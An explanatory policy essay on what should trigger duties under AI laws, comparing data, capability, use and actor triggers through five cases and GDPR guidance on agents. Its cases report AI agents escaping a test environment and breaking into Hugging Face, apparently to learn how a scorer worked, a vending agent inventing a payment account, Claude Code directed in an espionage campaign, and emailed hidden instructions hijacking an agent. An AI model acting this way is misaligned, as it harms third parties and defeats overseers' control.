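# Regulating AI by Data, by Capability or by Actor: Choosing What Triggers Legal Duties

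## What triggers a legal duty, and what a general-purpose agent is

A regulatory trigger is the fact that brings a legal duty into force. For example, selling alcohol triggers a shop's duty to hold a licence. Legislators have not settled on one trigger for laws on artificial intelligence (AI). A company may come under such a law because it handles information about people, because it trained a model with a very large amount of computing power, because it sells software meant for sorting job applicants, or because it is a large AI developer. One of these laws can therefore cover a product that another does not.

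The spread of general-purpose agents has made it harder to choose what should trigger a legal duty. These systems pursue a goal over many steps, operate other software, and take on tasks their makers never listed. Much product regulation depends on someone being able to state in advance what a product is for, which is difficult with these agents.

### Trigger, duty and duty-holder

Debates about AI regulation tend to confuse three questions: what triggers a law, what the law then requires, and who has to comply. "Model-based regulation", for instance, may mean a law triggered by a property of a model, or a law that requires something of the model, such as a safety test before release. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for rules aimed at large AI companies and distinguishes the two meanings. It points out that a statute could be triggered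 by a property of a model and still regulate the company's risky activities as a whole, including those unrelated to that model.

California has enacted something close to this. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to developers based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The heaviest duties apply only to developers that also meet a revenue test. These duties cover the company's own operations as well as its models, and they don't apply to a hospital that uses one of those models. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The framework must also cover the company's internal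 governance and the catastrophic risks of using its own models in-house. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those in-house risks.

A count of arithmetic operations therefore determines how a company vets access to its servers. The trigger and the duties can also vary separately. Developers that pass the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold still have to publish a shorter transparency report when they release a model, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. An objection to a draft law's trigger is therefore not in itself an objection to its duties. For example, Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize the compute threshold in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, but mostly don't criticize its safety plans and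 duty of care.

### Four kinds of trigger

Data is the oldest of the triggers now in use for AI. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when somebody processes personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, largely regardless of whether the tool is a spreadsheet or an agent. A legislator can also attach duties to the material on which a developer trains a model. A trigger based on personal data can miss dangerous models, because a model may not need such data to help someone break into a power station.

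A capability trigger imposes legal duties based on what a model can do. Regulators can test for abilities such as hacking, or use a stand-in such as training compute. Toner and Fist, summarizing a series of workshops on how to regulate the most advanced AI, found compute attractive because it is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and because it correlates strongly with ability for a given type of model. Tests measure dangerous abilities more directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if a law takes effect when a developer finds a dangerous property, the developer has a reason not to look for one.

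In the best-known part of the EU AI Act, a system's intended use triggers the legal duties. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists exam scoring, CV-sorting software and credit scoring among the high-risk uses. Whether a system falls under such a use depends on its "intended purpose". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, gives this as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The company that sells the system therefore has a large say in whether the trigger applies.

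The last kind of trigger is the actor. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The number of users could also be a trigger, and Toner and Fist mention the EU's rules for very large online platforms as a precedent. A company's size can also reduce its duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, extends some of the relief for small and medium-sized companies to firms that have just outgrown that category.

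"Actor" covers both those who make AI and those who use it. Under the AI Act, a provider is a person or organisation that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. Few people propose to regulate every bank and school that has AI, so deployers' duties usually depend on what they use AI for as well. Texas's HB 1709, a bill that the state's legislature considered until March 2025, would have covered corporate users larger than small businesses, but only where an AI system made decisions that materially affected access to things like jobs, loans or insurance.

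The EU's new ban on AI-made intimate images of people who have not consented has different triggers for providers and deployers, though the harm is the same. A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system intended for making such images, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce them. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make such images, so someone who uses the same poorly guarded system for lawful pictures does not break it.

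### Proxies, and how they miss

Legislators seldom make the harm itself the trigger for a legal duty, because by the time the harm can be observed, it is too late to prevent it. They usually use a proxy, which is something easy to measure that stands in for the risk. For example, bank supervisors want to know which bank's failure would drag down others, but this is hard to measure directly, so many financial institutions in the United States face different requirements according to their size. A rule based on size can be over-inclusive, meaning it covers cases that carry little of the risk, such as a huge bank with a conventional and well-secured business. It can also be under-inclusive, meaning it misses cases that do carry the risk, such as a small bank whose risky positions tie it to dozens of others.

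Medicines law instead requires approval for each new drug, whoever makes it. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to when the risk can change. What a firm does after a drug leaves the factory does not normally make that drug more dangerous, but a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They think the most advanced AI resembles banking in this respect. That seems right for a model that runs on its developer's own servers, where the company can loosen a safeguard or miss an intrusion at any time. The comparison fits less well when anyone can download the weights, because the developer cannot recall the model after release, just as a drug company cannot alter a pill it has already sold.

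People also have an incentive to game proxies. US financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, and Toner and Fist note that many individuals and businesses responded by splitting large payments into smaller ones. Toner and Fist expected AI developers to become similarly creative in how they count compute if the stakes were high enough.

Some critics would rather avoid technical proxies altogether. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that a compute threshold misses misinformation bots, which can do harm with modest resources, and recommends that regulators generally focus on a system's function and consequences. This is good advice for a CV sorter, but a general-purpose agent has no fixed function, and its consequences are known only after it acts.

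*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". It advises legislators to decide what outcome they want before picking a measure, and to leave room to replace the measure as well as adjust its value. How much error is tolerable also depends on the duty. Requiring a few harmless developers to publish a short report does little harm, but subjecting them to a licence requirement or a ban could shut out small firms. To avoid that, a drafter might accept a threshold that misses more of the developers it should cover.

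### Model, system and agent

In AI law, a trigger can attach to at least two things, a model or a system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture (the design that arranges those parameters), while a system consists of a model plus other components, including an interface for input and output. For example, ChatGPT was a system through which people typed questions to GPT-3.5, a model.

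Statutes do not clearly separate AI models from AI systems. SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a machine-based system that varies in autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The EU AI Act uses nearly the same words to define an AI *system*. Sun and colleagues collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, and many of those 43 describe a model only by its relation to a system.

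The difference can decide whether a remedy works. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the collection and processing of personal data to train the underlying model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. But Sun and colleagues observe that the restriction applied to the service, while the data may already have been embedded in the model, which the remedy did not reach. A Chinese court faced the opposite problem with AlienChat, a chat application that produced obscene material. It blamed the application's developers rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components of the application had drawn the material out.

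EU law has no separate definition of an AI agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* reports broad agreement that an agent must at least take in information from its environment and carry out actions that may affect that environment, for example by calling functions in other software. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and usually has an interface, which makes it an AI system, so the rules for both models and systems apply.

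Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to deal with the replies to a job advertisement. The model generates a first step, and the software around it carries out that step by opening the mailbox. The software returns the contents to the model, which generates the next step. Later steps might include reading the CVs, looking up a former employer with a search engine, ranking the candidates and drafting refusals. The loop runs until the task is finished or something stops it. This may take forty steps, and the owner sees only the last. The mailbox and the search engine are the agent's tools. Its memory is whatever the software stores between steps or sessions, so a candidate's details may still be there when the owner gives the agent an unrelated task a week later.

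The shop owner's one-line instruction has turned a general-purpose assistant into a CV sorter, a use on the EU's high-risk list, without changing how much compute went into training the model. The provider may never have mentioned recruitment. Different parties may also have supplied different parts of the agent, with the model coming from one company, the tools and memory from an integrator (a company that builds a product on another's model), and the goal from the shop.

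A general-purpose agent is a system that pursues goals over many steps, using tools, with little supervision and across tasks its maker did not list. One way the European Commission accounts for agency at the level of the model is by allowing a model's autonomy or use of tools to be decisive in designating it as a systemic-risk model, which carries extra duties. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. With this approach, it will find it hard to account for what an integrator adds later, or for the dozens or hundreds of individually unremarkable small models working in parallel that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe.

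### The laws that recur

The GDPR has applied since 2018 and mainly governs why and how organisations process personal data. The amended AI Act leaves it in place, with narrow exceptions such as permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias.

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Californian approach as letting companies design their own risk management while government bodies check the results. However, it lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces in implementing that approach.

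The EU AI Act combines two regimes. The European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. For systems, there are four levels. The Act bans nine practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, requires disclosure that certain others are AI, and leaves the rest unregulated. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, with an upper tier for those that pose systemic risk.

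The Act takes effect in stages, and the amending regulation postponed the most demanding ones. That regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, rules on staff AI literacy, the first eight prohibitions |
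| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement, including for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; end of the extra time for certain older systems to meet the rules on marking AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment |
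| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The delay came largely from a lack of technical standards for meeting the high-risk requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

In December 2026, therefore, the Act's rules that depend on the model already apply, but most of the rules that depend on intended use do not, except for the prohibitions and the transparency rules. An AI company selling an agent in Europe today has to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and if it also provides the underlying model, it has duties for that too. The high-risk rules will not apply to the shop owner's CV sorting for another year. Supervision also depends on who provides the system. Under the amendments, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive charge,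 with some exceptions, of systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group provides both. A national authority generally supervises an outside integrator's agent, even if it runs on the same model.

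## Listing the harms the law must catch

A drafter usually starts with the harms a law should prevent and works back to a trigger. For a toaster or a medicine, the drafter can infer most of those harms from what the product is for. With a general-purpose agent, the user sets the goal after buying it and the agent chooses the steps while it runs, so the harms are much harder to list.

### A shop with one purpose

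In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran an experiment that fixed the task and the goal and left only the steps open. Anthropic's report *Project Vend*, published that June, describes how the company and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation firm, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model's instructions were to make a profit by stocking a vending machine with popular products from wholesalers. It could search the web, keep notes, message customers, change prices and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves and, without telling the model, played the wholesaler.

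The agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. For a time it told buyers to send payments to an account it had made up. Anthropic shows the loss only in a chart, but the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua put it at about $200.

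Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on the experiment's second phase, describes agents that came close to making unlawful deals. That should concern a legislator more than bad pricing, which is mainly the shop's own problem. With newer models, better stock records and a second agent acting as chief executive, the shop had few loss-making weeks. Then an engineer asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a US law of 1958 bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, the shopkeeping agent tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

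The agent running an office snack shop came close to breaking both commodities law and employment law, though nobody had told it to trade futures or hire anyone. Even if Anthropic had honestly stated the shop's intended purpose, a regulator reading the statement would not have anticipated a trade in onion futures.

The largest reported loss came when Anthropic opened the set-up to outside customers, offering it to the Wall Street Journal for three weeks from mid-November 2025. According to Joanna Stern's account for the newspaper, republished by To Vima, the agent cut all its prices to zero after long exchanges with journalists. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and gave them away. By then it had lost more than $1,000. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) attributes this loss to the improved system, but Stern places it before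 the upgrade, when the older model was running the shop alone. The improved version did better for a while, then also gave everything away.

These are small sums, and many of the customers were trying to make the agent fail. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team behind the project, told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic's customers use. Newer models would probably avoid many of these mistakes, but a more capable agent can also take more kinds of action, so better models don't shorten the list of possible harms. Anthropic wrote that the project had exposed it to "the sheer variety of unexpected situations" that autonomy can produce.

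Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents strain three assumptions behind the EU AI Act: that someone can draw a boundary around a system when it goes into use, that the system's risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each company or person involved has a clearly separate role. Even the vending machine, which had only one job, strained the first two.

### Agents in use, and what their makers disclose

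Most agents on the market have no such limit. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. It includes only agents that could perform general-purpose tasks in practice, however their makers advertised them. Claude Code, which Anthropic sells as a programming tool, qualified because it can do many other things by writing code.

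The makers also advertise a wide range of uses. They advertise 12 of the 30 agents for research and gathering information, and 11 for automating work across a business, including human resources, sales and customer support. Seven makers emphasize that their agents can operate websites and other software, for example to fill in forms or place orders.

The number of people who use agents is harder to estimate. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from summer 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. "Experimenting" could mean a single trial, and Staufer and colleagues warn that such figures are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. The survey is also more than a year old.

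Outsiders can learn little about how safe these products are. The index has 240 safety fields, eight for each of the 30 agents, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them. The makers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 agents there was no information about third-party testing. Only four agents had their own safety reports: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For the rest, makers either relied on reports about the underlying model, which leave out the agent's tools and memory, or published no safety report.

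A company may have run a test even where the index has an empty field, because Staufer and colleagues worked from public information and only four companies sent substantive comments. But a legislator still can't list the harms of agents just by collecting them from the makers' documents. The index also leaves out systems that companies use only in-house, and most products from small, little-known developers. Both gaps matter in the cases below.

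### Five cases for testing a trigger

A drafter who cannot list every use of AI can still collect a few cases and test each proposed trigger against all of them. Of these five cases, 3 and 4 happened, and the other three are invented but ordinary.

Four facts about each case affect which trigger would work. The first is whether the case involved personal data, because data protection law applies only to such data. The second is whether the harm came before or after release, because many product rules begin to apply when a product goes on the market. The third is who could have prevented the harm, because a duty on anyone else would not have helped. The fourth is whether anyone could have foreseen the use, because a trigger based on intended use would otherwise fail.

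#### Case 1: A personal assistant sends health details to a merchant

A woman asks her personal assistant agent to buy a mattress. The agent searches her email for the delivery address and finds a hospital letter about her spinal surgery. It then writes in the order form's delivery notes that the customer is recovering from spinal surgery and needs the mattress carried upstairs. The shop now has her medical information, which it can keep or pass on.

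Nobody attacked the agent, and the note helped with the task. The woman could have prevented the disclosure by keeping the agent out of her mailbox, but that would have made it much less useful. The maker could have made the agent ask before sending anything private, but Staufer and colleagues found that browser agents with approval steps use them only for high-risk actions such as logging in and paying. She might therefore approve the price without seeing the note.

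The maker of an agent with access to email could easily foresee that it would sometimes pass on private details, but not that it would tell a mattress shop about an operation. Information that a patient and a hospital can properly share becomes a problem when it reaches a shop. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the AI Act does not adequately address agents that move between such contexts.

#### Case 2: A small firm ranks job applicants with an office agent

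Suppose a firm with a dozen employees buys a general office agent for invoices and letters, then tells it to rank 200 job applications. The agent puts people with gaps in their employment near the bottom, so several women who took time off to raise children don't get an interview. They have no reason to suspect that software ranked them. Staufer and colleagues studied 30 agents and, for 21 of them, found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is AI.

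The manager could have read the applications, or at least checked the ranking. The agent's provider could have tested it on hiring tasks or made it refuse them. But each would have had only partial knowledge. Providers of the business agents that Staufer and colleagues describe cannot anticipate every setting in which customers will use the product, and customers cannot inspect the model.

This use is the easiest of the five to foresee. Companies already advertise agents for human resources work, so any provider of an office agent can guess that some customers will use it for hiring, though the provider may not know which ones.

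#### Case 3: OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, agents running on two of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was released the same month. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

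Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company had informed law enforcement and was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers or partners, but it did not know whose model was responsible. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

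According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert set off an investigation on 19 July. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the main attack had ended, and told the public on 21 July. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), citing a talk OpenAI gave in August, reports that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

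Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an internal team noticed models reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI made repairs and restarted its tests, but the leaders of that response did not understand the significance of what the other team had seen. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

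The harm went beyond one company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had also entered four accounts on four other services. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets. The intrusion would have been serious whether or not those datasets contained information about people.

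OpenAI had not given the agents any task that involved Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that investigated at OpenAI's request, told Forlini that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A law that required intent would therefore have been hard to apply to this breach.

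Nobody would have put this attack on a list of uses, but OpenAI was testing these models because they might be good at hacking, and its staff had already seen agents leave the test environment. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their own models also hacked real systems during testing before release.

#### Case 4: An attacker directs a commercial agent

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case with a human attacker. In mid-September 2025 the company detected suspicious activity. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90%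 of the campaign, with people making perhaps four to six critical decisions in each intrusion.

Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It disclosed the campaign publicly on 13 November, about two months after first noticing it, but did not name the victims. Outsiders largely depend on Anthropic's account because the company holds the records of how people use Claude.

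The attackers took usernames, passwords and a large amount of private data. Some of this was almost certainly personal, although the group sought intelligence and targeted organisations. A legal duty would hardly deter a state-sponsored group, so prevention fell to Anthropic, which could watch for misuse, and to the targets, which could secure their systems.

Anthropic had already reported that summer that criminals were using Claude for hacking, so it could foresee this kind of misuse. But no provider would list espionage as an intended purpose.

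#### Case 5: A small firm makes an open model dangerous

A developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download. A security firm with eight employees fine-tunes the model, training it further on the firm's own material, to find flaws in clients' software. The new version can also break into other people's systems. The firm puts it online for other security researchers, and a criminal uses it to shut down a clinic's booking system.

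The firm had a good reason to want such a tool. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, their safety filters blocked much of the work. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these models as Anthropic's. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers. A law that kept small firms from using capable open models would also deprive defenders of them.

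This case involves two releases, first the original developer's and then the firm's. The dangerous ability appeared between them, while the firm was fine-tuning the model, and the harm came after both. The developer could have acted only before publishing the weights, while the firm could have tested its version or kept it private. The case need not have involved any personal data. The developer could foresee that somebody would modify its model, but it may never have heard of this firm. OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including open ones, will soon match the abilities of those that broke into Hugging Face, so a case like this hypothetical one may soon occur.

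### The four facts side by side

In each of the five cases, somebody could have foreseen the kind of harm, but in most, nobody could have named the particular use or victim in advance. The law can require precautions based on the kind of harm alone, but a trigger that depends on the provider naming a use works only if the provider can foresee that use.

| Case | Personal data | Before or after release | Who could have prevented it | Could anyone have foreseen the use? |
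|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Health details sent to a merchant | Yes, and they are the whole harm | After | The agent's maker; the user, at some cost | The kind of leak, but not this one |
| 2. Ranking job applicants | Yes | After | The firm; the agent's provider | Yes, though not which customers would do it |
| 3. Hugging Face intrusion | Possibly, but incidental | During in-house testing; OpenAI never released the main model | Mainly OpenAI | The hacking ability and the risk of escape, but not the target |
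| 4. Espionage campaign | Almost certainly, but not the main aim | After | The attackers; Anthropic; the targets, in part | Yes as misuse, never as an intended purpose |
| 5. Fine-tuned open model | None needed | After both releases; the ability appeared between them | The firm; the original developer, only before publishing the weights | That someone would modify the model, but not who or how |

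## Triggering duties by personal data and its movement

The GDPR already governs cases like the first two, in which an agent mishandled information about people. It doesn't mention agents, but it applies when an organisation processes personal data, which happens as soon as its agent opens a mailbox. The law applies even if nobody foresaw the use, so this trigger avoids the main difficulty that general-purpose agents pose. Complying with the duties is still difficult, because most of them require an organisation to know in advance what it will do with the data.

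The law requires an organisation to establish whether it is handling personal data, who the controller is (whoever decides why and how to process the data), what the purpose is, which legal ground permits the processing, and whether all of the data is necessary. Depending on the answers, the organisation may also have to write an impact assessment, provide human review of automated decisions, or safeguard data that leaves the EU.

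Suppose an engineering firm in Valencia gives a sales manager an agent with access to her email, calendar and web browser, and she tells it to arrange a two-day visit for four customers. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, gives the fullest account of how the GDPR applies to such an agent in its 71-page guidance, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). Three other authorities have published more tentative papers: the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions; the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO); and the Turkish authority, KVKK. Egemenoglu's *Approaches Of Turkish And International Authorities To Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the four, notes that the ICO's report is not formal guidance. None of the papers creates new duties.

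### Whose data, and who is responsible

The manager's mailbox is full of personal data, such as customers' phone numbers, a colleague's sick note and a message from her daughter's school. The agent creates more, since its activity logs can record both the people in the emails and the employee who instructs it. An agent used at work stays outside the GDPR only if it handles no information about people. The AEPD's example is a system that looks for anomalies in stock-market data, which is far narrower than a general-purpose agent.

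The GDPR exempts people acting for purely personal or household purposes, so the woman whose assistant told a mattress shop about her surgery broke no rule. The exemption does not cover the assistant's maker or the shop for their own use of her data. The AEPD's guidance does not address domestic use, but the ICO's list of new risks from agents includes assistants gathering personal information in one place.

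A firm in Valencia that uses an AI agent to process personal data is the controller of that data. The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, treats the agent as a means of processing, however much the agent decides for itself. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* agrees that organisations remain responsible, because they decide whether to deploy an agent and how much risk to tolerate.

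Other companies' roles depend on what they do with the data. A model provider that processes the emails on the firm's behalf is a processor, and the firm needs a contract with it. If the provider also keeps the emails to train its next model, it becomes a controller for that use. The hotel that takes the booking is a controller in its own right. A website that supplies an exchange rate has no role if nothing links the request to a person.

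The firm has to document these data flows and identify each recipient's role. With a human assistant it could do most of this beforehand, but the agent chooses websites as it works and may choose a booking service that nobody at the firm has heard of. The AEPD warns that an agent might also give consent or enter into contracts in the user's name. Among other remedies, it suggests a list of approved services, which would work but would make the agent less general.

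The law firm Bristows raises a more basic doubt about who counts as the controller. If it is whoever decides the purposes and means of processing, and the agent decides much of both, responsibility could lie with the agent's developer or with the company that set the task. Bristows suggests that authorities may hold the two jointly responsible, as they have in online advertising. The AEPD's simpler answer suits mistakes that the company could have prevented through its settings, but it suits design faults less well. Only the developer can fix those for every customer at once, and the GDPR regulates the processing of data, not the making of tools. The AI Act does regulate the makers, but it uses a different set of roles.

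### Purposes that form during the task

Under purpose limitation, an organisation that collects personal data for one stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. The firm's purpose is to arrange a visit. While looking for arrival times, the agent finds an old email in which one customer mentions a heart operation, so it asks the hotel for a room near the lift. To choose a restaurant, it looks up the visitors' social media pages and notes what they like, and so begins to compile profiles of the firm's customers, though nobody at the firm decided to do this.

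The EDPS's *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025), a forecast of technology trends, warns that agents may find new uses for personal data as they pursue a goal, and that it may be hard to determine beforehand what they will collect. A firm could protect itself by stating a purpose as broad as "assisting staff", but then the rule would restrict almost nothing. The ICO identifies such overly broad purposes as a risk and insists on a clear purpose for data collected both during development and while the agent runs.

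A change of purpose can also mean that the original legal ground for processing no longer applies. Of the six grounds in the GDPR, the firm would probably rely on legitimate interest. It would have to identify the interest, show that the processing is necessary, and check that the customers' rights do not outweigh it. According to Egemenoglu's summary, the Turkish authority warns that a firm may have to keep reassessing its original ground during a process with many steps. Webber, in *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, adds that drift can create new duties to inform people and may call for an impact assessment. No firm will make these assessments partway through a task unless the agent stops and waits. Bristows concludes that there may have to be limits on what a company lets an agent do.

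The heart operation poses a further problem because health is one of the "special categories" of data, which an organisation may process only under an exception such as explicit consent. The customer has never heard of the agent, so he can hardly have consented. The ICO also points out that an agent may infer such facts from data that looks harmless, even when its task has nothing to do with them.

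The AEPD is less concerned about legal grounds. It says that if an agent replaces an administrator who booked travel through the same services, the processing is the same and needs no new ground. That holds for an agent with a fixed routine. But in a later text, which apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* (2026) dates to 24 March, the AEPD warns that adding an agent usually changes the processing and requires a new compliance review.

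Even for a settled purpose, the firm may use only the data it needs. In the AEPD's example, someone checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list can download the whole list or ask the organiser a yes-or-no question. Webber asks whether a purchasing agent needs a supplier's litigation files when a risk score would do. Access to a mailbox is harder to limit, because the agent often can't tell which message matters until it has read several. Many of the companies and others who spoke to the ICO wanted users to choose in advance what an agent may see, while some preferred more open access because context makes the agent work better. The ICO itself says an organisation should not grant access just because the data might be useful later.

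Memory carries these problems from one task to the next. Two months after the visit, the manager asks the agent to prepare for a contract negotiation with the same customer. The agent recalls the heart operation and suggests that the customer may want to sell his company soon. To prevent this, the AEPD recommends dividing memory by type of processing, and if necessary by case and by user, with strict limits on how long data is kept. If someone asks, the firm must also be able to find and erase what the agent remembers about them, which the EDPS expects to be very difficult.

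### Impact assessments and automated decisions

A controller must carry out an impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The AEPD does not think every agent requires one. The same agent may need an assessment for some work and not for other work, and a company that already has an assessment should review it when it introduces an agent. But the AEPD observes that the same input can lead an agent to take very different sequences of actions over time, which makes any advance check less reliable.

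It therefore suggests a cruder minimum, the "Rule of 2", which browser developers devised for security in 2021 and others have since adapted to agents. With precautions, an agent may do any two of these things, but never all three: take in material that nobody has vetted, reach sensitive information, and act without approval. The sales manager's agent does all three, because anyone can email her, her mailbox is confidential and the agent sends replies. A stranger could email her hidden instructions to forward the customer list, and the agent might comply. The firm would have to make a person approve outgoing messages or remove one of the other two permissions. Here a data protection authority has borrowed a different sort of trigger, which depends on a combination of permissions and would work much the same way for an agent with access to trade secrets.

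Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person from being based solely on automated processing, unless the person explicitly consents, a contract with them requires it, or a law authorises it. Rejecting a job applicant has such an effect, unlike choosing a hotel. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 may still apply to the firm that ranked 200 applicants if a manager made the final choice after reading only the top ten applications.

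According to Bristows, the UK has narrowed its prohibition on automated decisions to those that use special-category data, though people can still contest other automated decisions and ask for human review. Because job applicants often mention their health or political views, even the narrower prohibition affects a lot of hiring.

Many of an agent's actions are not decisions about anyone in this sense. For example, Article 22 does not apply when an agent emails a file to the wrong recipient. The AEPD recommends designing such actions so that someone can reverse them.

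### Data that crosses a border

The GDPR imposes extra duties when personal data leaves the EU. The transfer is allowed only if the Commission has recognised the destination's protection as adequate, the sender uses safeguards such as approved contract clauses, or a narrow exception applies. The firm in Valencia may have met these conditions for its American model provider, but its agent then pastes an email into a translation website that runs in another country. Webber recommends keeping detailed records within the EU and sending out only what the outside service needs, such as a yes-or-no answer or a code in place of a name. If the safeguards are missing, the AEPD tells controllers to consider redesigning the agent or choosing another.

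The US Justice Department's bulk-data rule, in force since April 2025, has a national security purpose and a narrower trigger. It restricts American companies from giving certain countries, including China and Russia, or people and companies linked to them, access to large quantities of sensitive data about Americans. The rule applies to human genomic data on more than 100 people, health or financial data on more than 10,000, and combinations of ordinary identifiers on more than 100,000, counted over twelve months. It prohibits selling such data to these recipients, but allows supplier, employment and investment contracts with them if the company meets set security requirements. Unlike the GDPR, the rule covers even data that a company has anonymised, because a foreign intelligence service may be able to identify the people it describes.

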